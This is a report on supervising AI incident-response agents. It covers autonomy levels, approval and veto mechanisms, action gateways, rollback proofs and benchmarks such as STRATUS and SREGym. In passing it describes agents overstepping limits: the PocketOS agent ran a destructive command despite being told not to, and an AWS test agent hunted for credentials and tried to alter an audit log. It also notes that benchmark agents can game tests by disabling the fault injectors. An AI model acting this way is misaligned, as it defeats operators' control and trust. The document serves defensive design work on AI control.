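Google divides the work into five functions: monitoring the service, investigating problems, approving a particular change, actuating it (making the change), and self-directing, which means planning several steps and adjusting them along the way. At each of Google's levels, automation takes over more of these functions.

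| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Actuate | Self-direct | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person | None |
| L1 | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Advice |
| L2 | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person | Approval |
| L3 | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person | Unattended |
| L4 | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Self-directed |

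The table follows the one in Papapanagiotou and colleagues, although their text says that humans do everything at L0 and that automated monitoring begins at L1. At L2, the agent can make changes but has no authority to decide on them. It gains that authority at L3.

Moving from L0 to L1 requires little more than tools that engineers are willing to use, since a wrong suggestion has no effect until a person follows it. For L2, Google wants greater confidence that the system proposes the right action, along with a safe way to carry it out. Google considers the move from L2 to L3 critical. The system must show high precision and reliability in well-defined scenarios, behind strong safety controls, and the required rigour increases with the risk of acting unsupervised. To reach L4, the system must handle complex incidents from start to finish, including changing its approach when the first remedy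 fails. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no numerical threshold for any of these moves.

An operator can benefit a good deal from L1 without granting the agent any authority. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause, and found that the hypothesis alone reduced the average time to mitigation by 10%. It also reports a reduction of about 44% for incidents supported by dashboards that gather the evidence for that particular incident. Both figures are Google's own, and Google does not explain how it made the second comparison.

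The boundary between L3 and L4 is less clear in practice than in the table. If an alert persists after a mitigation, Google's AI Operator investigates again and forms a new strategy. An agent that works this way and has permission for single restarts could restart one server after another, which amounts to a plan that nobody approved. The shop can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts in the action class, for example to one restart of the same server per hour, after which the agent has to call someone.

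### Older scales and conflicting numbers

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can automate the analysis heavily and still leave the decision to a person when mistakes would be serious. For telecom networks, the industry body TM Forum publishes levels of autonomy that run from 0 for manual operation to 5 for full autonomy.

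The same level number means different things in different schemes. Malik's levels start with an agent that advises (0) and one that acts after approval (1). At level 2 the agent acts alone and people review its work afterwards, and at level 3 it acts without human involvement in approved categories. Malik's level 2 therefore lacks the approval of each change that Google's level 2 requires. The top levels differ even more. Google's L4 agent plans its own response to an incident, while Malik's level 4 agent can rewrite its own operating procedures. Malik's level 4 grants more authority, because the agent can change the procedures that earned it people's trust.

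A buyer should therefore ask what a level permits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* offers a compact way to write this down. It defines each level *k* as

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ, *W*ₖ, *G*ₖ)

where *R* is the set of tools that only read, *W* is the set of tools that can change something, and *G* is the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks or a person's approval. (The survey uses longer symbols for the two sets of tools.) For restarts at the approval step, *R* might contain the shop's telemetry and its release history, *W* the restart of one payment server, and *G* an engineer's consent. At the unattended step, *R* and *W* stay the same. Only *G* changes, with an automatic check of the other servers' health in place of the engineer.

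Written this way, reducing supervision means replacing one gate with another, and the operator has to show that the new gate is good enough. The survey found little evidence of this kind. Research on agents that read and diagnose is comparatively strong but becomes much less complete as agents get closer to changing a live system.

### Supervision between approval and none

Google's levels jump from approving every action to approving none. Operators have four intermediate options.

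With a **veto window**, the agent announces an action, waits for a fixed time and goes ahead unless somebody objects. The window has to be shorter than the time until harm and long enough for a person to read and think. At 3 a.m. there may be nobody there to object, in which case the window only delays the action, so the shop should use one only when an engineer has confirmed that she is watching.

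**Notification** tells people about an action as it happens or just after. Google often notifies people at L3. A message helps if the reader can still limit the damage, so notification suits a drain at low traffic but is nearly useless for a deletion. If an agent sends forty restart messages a week, people will also learn to ignore them and miss the one that matters. The agent can avoid this by sending messages only for unusual cases.

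**Review afterwards** means a person examines every action later, as in Malik's level 2. Nobody has to decide during an incident, so the reviewer can check whether the diagnosis was right as well as whether the alert cleared. A reviewer who saw the shop's restarts together might notice that most followed the same release.

A **sampled audit** applies the same examination to a random selection, which saves time but finds problems slowly. Suppose that 2 of the shop's 40 weekly restarts are wrong and an engineer audits 4 of the 40. The chance that her sample includes at least one wrong restart is

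1 − (36 × 35) / (40 × 39) ≈ 19%

so she would need about five weeks on average to see the first one, and by then the agent would have made about ten. That delay is acceptable for restarts, where each error costs a few payments. For an action that could lose orders, it is not.

Different forms of supervision can cover different risks in the same class of actions. The shop could let the agent restart servers unattended, have it send a message only when the same server needs a second restart, and audit a tenth of the other restarts.

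### Why autonomy belongs to an action class

Any single autonomy setting for an agent has to be either too strict for restarting a server or too loose for deleting a database. Vendors and managers nevertheless often describe autonomy as a property of the whole product.

An agent's record with one class of action is also weak evidence of how it will handle another. A thousand successful restarts show that the agent can recognise a stuck server and that restarting it does little harm, but not that the agent can tell when the standby database is a few seconds behind. Granting authority separately for each class also lets the operator withdraw one grant and keep the others when something goes wrong. Malik's system works this way for categories of incident, reducing the agent's authority only in categories with too many failures.

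Setting supervision by model is even less suitable than setting it by agent, because the same model can run both a read-only assistant and an agent with full control of a cluster. The danger comes from the tools and permissions the model is given. The choice of model still matters, since a new model may behave differently in every class of action at once.

A stronger alternative is to grant autonomy by type of incident. This matches how operations teams already organise their work, but an incident type specifies only when the agent may act, not which actions it may take. A rule such as "Handle slow payments without asking" would permit a restart, a rollback or a database failover. Malik's system avoids this problem by also restricting which devices each agent can touch and classifying its actions by risk.

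One objection is that narrow grants require too many rules. Thirty kinds of action on fifty services under three sets of conditions give 4,500 combinations, and no team would keep that many rules up to date. Outdated rules would bring back the inherited permissions that narrow grants are meant to remove.

The number is misleading, because a team only has to write down the exceptions to a strict default. If every unlisted change requires approval, the shop has to list only two kinds of unattended action, restarts and small additions of capacity, to cover about 98% of the actions in its table. Services with the same design can share one rule. Software can also generate the narrow permissions, as AWS's products do.

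The objection is stronger for combinations of actions, because permissions that are safe individually may be dangerous together. Restarting one server is harmless, and so is draining a site at night, but an agent that drains one site while restarting servers at the other two can leave the shop short of capacity. A table of action classes does not prevent this. Preventing it requires a limit on the total of all changes in progress, enforced outside the agent.

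### What products allowed in December 2026

Google's AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, but the software that checks the agent's requests can send an L3 action to a person when it detects unusual risk. Google therefore uses L2 both as a stage on the way to L3 and as a fallback. AI Operator is an internal system, so nobody outside Google can inspect how it separates minor incidents from critical operations.

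Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two modes. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the agent in Review mode proposes a change to the customer's Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. A new agent starts in Review, but this general setting is only a fallback. Customers set the mode separately for each scheduled task and each response plan (the instructions for one type of incident), and both default to Autonomous. Customers who want to approve every change therefore need to check the mode of each task and plan.

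The mode applies to a trigger, so an Autonomous response plan grants autonomy by type of incident and has the weakness described above. Two other controls limit that autonomy. First, the agent needs permission to reach a resource, and Microsoft explains that an agent without it has to request temporary access from a user, even in Autonomous mode. Second, customers can set rules for individual tools that allow an action, refuse it or require the agent to ask first. These rules override the mode and are the product's closest equivalent to action classes. Customers also need them because Review mode does not cover actions outside the infrastructure, such as sending an email or posting a message.

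Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching a trigger to Autonomous if people always approve it. In that time, the shop would see 80 to 160 restart cases and probably no database failovers.

AWS moved quickly from read-only to write permissions for its **DevOps Agent**. In December 2025, it advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. The policy with ten named operations followed in June 2026. In August, AWS replaced it with one that allows everything except nine groups of operations, most of which concern accounts, identity and access.

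The new policy sets only an outer limit on the agent's permissions, so individual grants can still be narrow. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) quotes AWS documentation that describes several further restrictions. An operator has to approve every change. The agent then receives temporary credentials for the approved operation and its target, and AWS's software can create these only for operations on a list that AWS maintains. Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources, alter the boundaries on its own permissions, or pass a role to another service, which could extend its reach indirectly.

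Takayama tested this on two deliberately broken networks. In one, the repair required a new firewall rule, which the broad policy allowed but AWS's list did not, so the agent could not proceed. In the other, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama clicked "Approve", and the application recovered. These trials show that the restrictions exist, but two are too few to show how well the agent chooses its repairs.

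Approvals may vary in scope. AWS's developer reference page *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples of buttons an operator might see, but doesn't define how much the second one covers. Customers should find out what it covers before they use it. They can also keep the agent away from production entirely. In an AWS walkthrough, the DevOps Agent's findings go to Kiro, which edits the code or configuration by itself and submits the change for review. A developer's approval then starts the normal release process.

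The AWS Ops Agent, the DevOps Agent's successor, reviews changes before they reach production and helps investigate and resolve problems, according to MarketBeat. MarketBeat's report on the launch does not mention approval, and it is unconfirmed whether the new product keeps the DevOps Agent's restrictions, so customers should not assume that it still requests approval before each change.

**AWS Continuum**, which finds and fixes security flaws, comes closest to granting autonomy by class. It starts in "learn mode", where it explains each recommendation and a person decides. Customers can later move it to "enforce mode", which automates fixes according to categories and risk profiles they define. AWS also separates quick, reversible mitigations, which Continuum can apply within the customer's limits, from permanent fixes, which go through the team's usual process. For instance, the shop could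 let Continuum block access to a vulnerable page at once and leave the code patch to its developers. El Español's *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Continuum was still in a restricted preview for authorised customers in four regions.

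## Building limits that hold whatever the agent decides

A table of action classes restricts nothing until software enforces it. The PocketOS agent had an instruction not to run destructive commands, and it ran one anyway. A person who approves every action can stop such a command. Before removing that approval step, an operator needs limits that work the same way whether the agent is right, mistaken or under an attacker's influence.

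Systems outside the agent should enforce these limits, because the error that leads an agent to a harmful action may also lead it to decide that the action is allowed. An agent that drains a healthy site because of a planted log line could also conclude from that line that the site is exempt from the limits. MarketBeat (2026) reports an AWS experiment in which an agent that needed a software package looked for cloud credentials and tried to alter an audit log. According to AWS, restrictions outside the agent blocked these attempts. External limits also continue to apply when the operator replaces the model, whereas what the operator learned about the old model's caution may not apply to the new one.

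The usual design puts an action gateway between the agent and production. This software checks every requested change against fixed rules and can refuse it. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, every change to the system passes through a single such gateway. The gateway protects production only if the agent cannot bypass it. The shop can test this by using the agent's credentials to send a harmless traffic change directly to its load balancer, which should reject the change.

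### One drain request, step by step

At 9 p.m. the shop's three sites, A, B and C, each run at 40% of capacity. A faulty network device at B makes 5% of the payments there fail, and the agent asks the gateway to drain B.

The gateway first checks who sent the request. The agent has its own identity, separate from any engineer's. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google requires this so that agents can never perform actions reserved for people and so that the records attribute every change to the agent that made it. The shop's agent may read telemetry and submit requests, but it can't change anything directly. Separating permission to read data from permission to make changes takes some care, because one system may allow both. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, the software layer that carries requests between services, which reports on traffic and can also redirect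 it.

Permission to drain B exists only for this request, covers one operation on one site, and expires after 15 minutes. The gateway holds the permission and makes the change itself, so the agent never has a credential it could reuse elsewhere. A short lifetime makes a leaked credential less useful, but it does little to stop a bad command, since the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

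Next, the gateway checks for an open incident that affects B. An agent that can open incidents could open one to justify its own action, so the shop accepts only incidents opened by a person or by an alert on failed payments.

The gateway then performs a **dry run**, which reports what a command would change without making the change. This may reveal that B also serves the order-status page, which the agent had not mentioned. However, a dry run predicts only the new configuration, not whether customers' browsers will retry their payments or how the other sites will perform.

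The **capacity check** deals with part of that question. If *n* equal sites each run at load *u* and one of them leaves, the others will each run at

*u* × *n* / (*n* − 1)

The gateway permits an unattended drain only if every remaining site would stay within the 70% limit from the previous section. At 9 p.m., with each of the three sites at 40%, draining one would put the other two at 40% × 3/2 = 60%, so the gateway permits it. At 6 p.m., with each site at 55%, the same drain would have put the other two at 82.5%, so the gateway would have blocked an unattended drain.

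The gateway has to look up the load itself, because if it used a figure supplied by the agent, the limit would depend on the agent. It also has to check each site separately. Suppose a release has temporarily taken a fifth of C's servers out of service. After the drain, the average load on A and C would be about 67%, which looks acceptable, but C alone would be at 75%.

The release is one example of a **concurrent change**. Another is the network team's automation asking to drain A at the same moment. Each request passes the capacity check on its own, but together they would send C 120% of its capacity. The gateway therefore has to check and reserve capacity in a single step, so that its check of the second request accounts for the first. The reservation also prevents the error of the delayed Enactor at AWS, whose check was out of date by the time it acted.

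A **rate limit** allows at most one drain an hour and prevents more than one site from being out of service at once. This stops an agent from draining site after site as the errors follow the traffic, however convincing its explanation sounds.

The gateway now makes its first change, moving a tenth of B's traffic to A and C. This should raise A and C from 40% to 42% each. If they reach 46% instead, something is adding traffic that the plan left out, probably retries. The gateway waits two minutes, moves half of B's traffic, waits another two minutes and then moves the rest. At the shop's average rate of traffic, about 25 payments a minute go through B, so at most five payments fail during the four minutes of waiting. If B were failing every payment, up to 100 could fail in that time, and a shorter wait would make sense.

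During each wait, the gateway runs a **health check** on what customers experience, such as the share of payments that succeed at A and C. If the share falls below a value that the shop fixed in advance, the gateway performs a **rollback** by restoring the original traffic settings, which it saved before it started. It does this without asking the agent whether the drain is working.

The shop depends on a gateway like this during an outage. If the gateway fails or can't get a reading, it should refuse the agent's requests, and engineers need a way to make changes without it.

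### How Google's gateway works

Google's gateway is called Actus. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call it the Actuation Agent. That name is slightly misleading, because Actus enforces boundaries they describe as deterministic, while AI Operator reasons about incidents.

AI Operator chooses from a filtered catalogue of mitigations, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. It submits its choice to Actus as a request called EvaluateAction, never as a script to run. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan. It then does a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. After carrying out the plan, Actus keeps polling the infrastructure to check whether the mitigation worked. It also gives engineers an emergency stop.

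Actus sets the level of autonomy for each request at the moment of execution. Suppose AI Operator requests an action at L3, which requires no approval. If Actus detects a raised risk score or an unusual state in production, it downgrades the request to L2, holding the action and sending an approval request to an engineer. This downgrade affects only that request, whereas a demotion moves a whole class of actions to closer supervision.

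In the shop, the 6 p.m. drain would take this route. The engineer who receives it could approve it, reject it or approve only part of it. A and C are at 55%, and each can take another 15 points before reaching 70%. Together they can absorb 30 of B's 55 points, so she could move just over half of B's traffic and leave the rest.

The downgrade triggers when production is in an unusual state, as it is during most serious outages. Approval requests will therefore tend to arrive together, when engineers have the least time to read them. An unanswered request should expire without any action, because otherwise the agent would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and nobody would be watching for requests to veto.

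Google also holds that no tool behind the gateway should be able to take down production on its own, whoever calls it. The capacity check for a drain therefore applies to both agents and people, which protects against tired engineers as well as faulty agents. But an engineer sometimes has a good reason to exceed a limit, so the shop would want an override that works only with a person's identity.

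The case for Actus is based on its design rather than measured results. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but do not report how often Actus refused or downgraded a request, how it calculates the risk score, or how many harmful actions passed its checks.

### Undo as a formal property

Rollback in the drain example means restoring a few saved settings. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) states the general idea of rollback as a property and proves it. STRATUS is a research system in which four agents detect faults, diagnose them, carry out mitigations and undo failed ones. Fixed program logic decides which agent runs when.

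The property needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁ × |*A*| + *w*₂ × |*V*| + *w*₃ × |*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service agreements and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Transactional Non-Regression, or TNR, then requires that severity never rises above its value when the agents first detected the failure, in any state visible outside a mitigation attempt. It rests on three assumptions:

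1. **One writer at a time.** Only one agent can change the system at any moment, and no other agent can interrupt it.
2. **Faithful undo.** Undoing a failed attempt restores the earlier state exactly.
3. **Bounded risk.** One attempt contains at most *K* commands. Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20, after tests in which success rates levelled off at about 15 steps.

The algorithm treats each attempt as a transaction, a group of steps that either takes effect as a whole or leaves no trace:

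1. Record the current state.
2. Run the commands in order.
3. Measure the severity again. If the system has not crashed and the severity is no higher than before, keep the changes. Otherwise, undo them all.

The proof is by induction. Let *b* be the severity when the agents detect the failure. The first attempt starts at *b*. If the system keeps the changes, severity is at most *b*, and if it undoes them, severity returns to *b*. The next attempt therefore also starts at or below *b*, and the same argument applies to every later attempt.

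In one example, draining a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the system keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the system undoes the change, which returns severity to 15.

STRATUS enforces the assumptions partly by refusing commands. The agents that detect and diagnose problems have read-only access. The mitigating agent can't delete a namespace (a whole section of a cluster) or open an interactive session. It also can't chain commands together, because checking every possible combination isn't feasible. Before each change, the system saves the affected object's old state on a stack. To undo an attempt, it restores these states from latest to earliest. If an action can't be undone, the system rejects it or replaces it with one that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

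Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into small running systems. With the model GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 mitigation problems on AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the best existing agent. On ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2%. They then removed parts of the system and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
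|---|---|---|
| Retries after undoing the failed attempt | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retries without undoing it | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Makes one attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

The comparison suggests that undo helps an agent succeed, in addition to limiting the damage it does. Without undo, an agent that retries has to repair its own failed attempts as well as the original fault. With only 13 problems, the percentages are rough, but solving six more is hard to dismiss. The models are from 2024, and a newer one might find the right repair sooner and need undo less often.

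The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because in eight problems the injected fault disappeared when the affected programs restarted, so restarting them one by one was enough. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting may not fix lasting faults, such as a wrong setting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, classes the evidence for STRATUS as benchmark-based and cautions that every report of such agents in production comes from the company that built them, without independent replication.

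### Where undo fails

TNR does not cover severity during an attempt, so a peak of 30 does not violate it, even if customers' payments fail for those minutes. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and five times or more in over 30%. On a live service, each of those failed attempts could have harmed customers. The limit *K* does not prevent this, because it only limits the number of commands, and one command can stop every payment.

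The proof also assumes that only agents change the system, but a live service can get better or worse by itself. If traffic falls while the agent applies a useless or mildly harmful repair, severity may fall too, and the system will keep the repair.

Deleted data is the most obvious loss that undo can't reverse. Moving files to a backup volume works for files that nobody has changed since. A database in use is harder, because undoing one change may erase others that came later. At the average rate of traffic, restoring the shop's payment database to its state ten minutes earlier would erase the records of about 740 payments. The severity measure might not show this loss, since missing orders don't necessarily trigger an alert.

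**Sent messages** leave the operator's control. If the agent mistakenly emails customers that their payments failed and asks them to try again, the shop can send a correction, but some customers will already have paid twice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with the outside world may need compensation, meaning a new action that makes up for the old one. Refunding the second payment would be compensation, but somebody has to design it for each case.

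**Load that has moved elsewhere** may stay there after the rollback. Suppose the drain overloads A and C, and payments begin to queue. Restoring the traffic settings stops new work from arriving, but the queues remain, and customers' retries may keep them full. AWS had this problem in October 2025, when the disruption continued long after the addresses were repaired. A rollback can also be the wrong choice. If B fails completely during the drain, restoring the old settings sends a third of customers to a site that is down. The gateway therefore has to check the rollback's destination as carefully as it checked the original drain.

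**Other writers** break the first assumption. STRATUS can use a lock to stop its own agents from changing the system at the same time, but the lock does not restrain an engineer or the cluster's control software. If an engineer corrects a traffic setting during the agent's attempt, an exact undo will remove her correction. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for groups of agents, allows several writers. It logs each action, records which later steps depend on it and rolls back only the affected ones, while locks keep agents from using the same resource at once. It too can protect only against writers that use the protocol. A simpler safeguard is to compare the current state with the one the agent left behind. If they differ, another writer has made a change, and the gateway should call a person instead of undoing anything.

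### Fixed rules, policy code and automated reasoning

Operators can express a gateway's limits in three ways, and most will need more than one.

| | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Programmers build each condition into the gateway or a tool | Simple, fast and easy to test | Rules end up scattered across tools, and changing one means changing software |
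| Policy code | A separate file holds the rules, and an engine applies them to each request | People can review and test all the rules together | Two reasonable rules may combine badly without anyone noticing |
| Automated reasoning | A solver searches for any request that the rules allow but a requirement forbids | It covers cases that nobody thought to test | The proof covers only the written rules and the facts supplied |

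The command restrictions in STRATUS are fixed rules that, as Chen and colleagues admit, may not catch every destructive action. Any list of forbidden commands has this problem. A list of permitted commands is safer because it blocks any command its author forgot to include.

Policy code uses a language such as Cedar, which AWS's *Prove It Part 2* discusses together with formal logic. In simplified form, the shop's policy might read:

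```
allow the payments agent to drain a payment site
when an incident is open at that site
and no other site is out of service
and every remaining site would stay at or below 70% load
```

Suppose a second rule lets the agent adjust each site's share of traffic to balance the load. Setting a share to zero drains the site without any capacity check. A reviewer who reads the rules separately could easily miss this. Automated reasoning can find it by using a solver to search for any permitted request that would push a site above 70%. If the solver finds one, engineers can study it. If it proves there is none, the requirement holds for every request that the rules describe. AWS has long used this technique on access permissions, and *Prove It Part 1* describes Zelkova, the AWS engine that checks customers' access policies this way.

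**AWS Greenlight** blocks every tool and network destination that a team has not allowed. It was in preview in December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to resources that the agent should not reach. Before approving a change, a team can see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent checks each call against the approved rules.

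In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claims that the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim that agents can't break rules is plausible for calls that pass through the gateway, but the claim about misinterpretation is too strong. A language model interprets the company's documents when it drafts the rules, and only the people who approve the rules can tell whether the interpretation is correct. Rules drafted from past calls may also permit whatever the agent was already doing, including its mistakes.

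Garman also argues that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The chance is roughly 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if errors are independent and any one ruins the task. This is a good argument for checking every step, but it is little evidence of how much Greenlight helps. If half the errors broke a rule and Greenlight caught all of those, the chance of finishing without an uncaught error would rise to only about 61%.

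Any policy that names an agent also needs a reliable way to recognise it. **AWS IAM for Agents** gives each agent a verifiable identity, so it doesn't have to borrow an employee's permissions, as inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) adds that sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, get identities too. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that distinguishes agents even when they share a role. AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent, and customers can use the identity in access policies and to trace actions afterwards. The shop could then let its payments agent request drains but refuse the same request from an agent that writes sales reports.

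The AWS IAM Credential Broker, a related feature in preview, needs more caution. It gives agents access to systems outside AWS, according to @IT's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* (2026). For systems that use OAuth, a standard way of granting access, the agent's code receives only short-lived tokens, so there is no lasting key to leave in a file, as there was at PocketOS. But the broker also supplies API keys, which an agent could still leave in a file. After a user approves access once, the broker renews the tokens automatically, so access can last much longer than any single token. When the agent acts on a user's behalf, it has that user's permissions, which may be broad if the user is an engineer. For unprompted actions, where no user is present, the agent's own narrow identity is the better choice.

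### What the limits let through

Individually safe actions can add up to harm. Suppose each drain interrupts 30 payments and the gateway permits one drain an hour. An agent that drained and restored sites all day would obey the limit and interrupt about 20,000 payments in four weeks, nearly seven times the shop's error budget of 3,000. A rate limit only protects against sudden bursts, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. It could let the agent's actions use a tenth of the error budget, which is 300 failed payments or ten drains in four weeks, and require approval after that. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* includes such execution budgets among the conditions it recommends operators write down for each level of autonomy.

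Limits on totals work only for harm that somebody measures. The shop's 40 weekly restarts come to about six a day, so a limit of ten a day would never stop them, and the faulty cache that causes them would stay in the software. Any limit high enough for the normal volume of work will also allow a recurring fault that has become part of that volume.

A gateway is even less able to catch a permitted action taken for the wrong reason. Suppose payments at B were failing because a flawed release had gone to B first, and the network device was fine. Draining B would pass every check because the incident is open, A and C have room, and payments recover as soon as the traffic moves. The agent would then wrongly record a network fault. If the same release went out to A and C the next morning, payments would fail there too, and customers couldn't be moved to B because it would still be out of service.

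An engineer asked to approve that drain might have noticed that only site B had the new release. Greenlight could verify that the request obeyed the rules, and Actus could verify that an incident was open, but neither could verify that the agent had found the right cause. To learn how often the agent is right, the shop has to compare its diagnoses with the actual causes of faults that are already understood.

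## Testing an agent before it can change anything

An operator can measure how often an agent's diagnoses are right without letting it change anything in production. The agent can work on recorded telemetry, on a copy of a service that testers have broken on purpose, or on the operator's own past incidents. These tests measure different things, and an operator can easily mistake a good score on one for evidence that the agent is safe in production.

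### Grades of evidence and the evaluation ladder

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for a system by the most demanding setting in which somebody has evaluated it.

| Grade | Setting | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has tested | The design is feasible | How well it performs |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | How accurate the system is compared with others | How it copes with faults that arise naturally |
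| E2 | Past production incidents, evaluated offline | Accuracy on a realistic mix of incidents | How it would do without hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, shadow mode or a component in production use | People use the system | Whether outcomes improve |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | The effect on recovery and on harm | The effect of other actions |

A grade applies only to the component that somebody evaluated. If the shop's agent has collected telemetry from production for a year but has diagnosed only old incidents, the collector has E3 evidence and the diagnosis has E2.

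Zhao and colleagues also arrange test settings in an evaluation ladder, where each rung adds more interaction with the system and more risk. In the shop, the rungs would look like this:

| Rung | What the agent does | What the test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static data | Looks for the cause of a failure in a fixed set of telemetry | Whether it can find causes in recorded data | Whether a repair would work |
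| Replay | Investigates the shop's past incidents | Accuracy on the shop's own mix of faults | Accuracy without hindsight |
| Sandbox | Repairs a broken copy of the payment service | Whether it can use its tools and restore the copy | Whether natural faults would go the same way |
| Shadow mode | Follows live incidents but changes nothing | Whether its judgement holds up on live incidents | What its actions would have done |
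| Canary production | Makes one kind of reversible change in a small part of production | The effect of that change | The effect of larger or different changes |

The rule for using the ladder is that nobody may claim more than the highest rung tested supports.

A sandbox is above replay on the ladder because the agent can make repairs there, but it is graded only E1, below replay's E2, because its faults are artificial. Replay uses real faults, but the agent can't repair them, so the shop needs both tests before it goes any further.

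### What the evidence covered in 2026

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems and classed 14 as advisers, which work from evidence that a person or a fixed program supplies. Another six chose their own queries but had read-only access. None made changes that a person had approved one by one, and two could change a service on their own within fixed limits.

One of the two is Nissist, which follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its tools support and passing the rest to an engineer. It was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which is rated E3 but did not measure outcomes in production. The other is STRATUS, the research system that undoes its failed repairs, and its benchmark results are rated E1. The only E4 result in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed is for Narya, an older system that prevents virtual machine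 failures.

Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. The audit covers only research papers found by August 2026 and excludes marketing claims, which helps explain why the approval step is empty even though Google and AWS both run agents that way. Evidence also gets thinner as agents gain authority, because measuring how often an agent's actions do harm in production requires letting it act there.

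### Repairing a system that testers have broken

AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, is one of the two older benchmarks that let an agent make repairs. It starts a cloud application made of many small services, sends it artificial traffic, injects a fault and gives the agent the resulting telemetry (*RIVA*, 2026). *AOI* (2026) used a version with 86 scenarios. The agent has to detect a problem in 32 of them, locate it in 28, explain it in 13 and repair it in 13. An agent can therefore score high on AIOpsLab even if it repairs very little. ITBench, the other benchmark, covers security and other IT work as well as incidents.

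A benchmark's checks determine what counts as a successful repair. According to *Incident-Arena*, by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert has cleared. The shop's restart would pass both checks but leave the faulty cache in place. This is how restarts alone could solve nearly half of ITBench's repair problems.

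An agent can also cheat by switching off the programs that inject the faults. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, point out that both benchmarks run these programs where the agent can find and stop them. Their own benchmark hides them. It has 90 problems on live test systems, including disk errors and several faults at once. The agent first submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair, which counts only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

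Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times, both without and with noise (small, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves). Each cell below gives the result without noise, then with it.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
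| STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

These models date from early 2026 and newer ones may well do better, so the pattern is more useful than the exact scores. Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, because the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit that anomaly.

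The results also depend heavily on the kind of failure. On 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3% in a quiet system. On the 13 problems with failures new to SREGym, it repaired 59.0%, and both diagnosed and repaired only 17.9%. One of the new failures resembles the shop's slow checkout. Clark and colleagues set a very short timeout and 30 retries, applied heavy traffic and then briefly slowed the processors. The requests timed out and retried together, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the processors had recovered. In problems of this sort, no agent identified both the application's settings and the shortage of resources that together caused the failure. In another problem, a disk was failing, but the agents attributed the failure to the application's error handling and none checked the disk.

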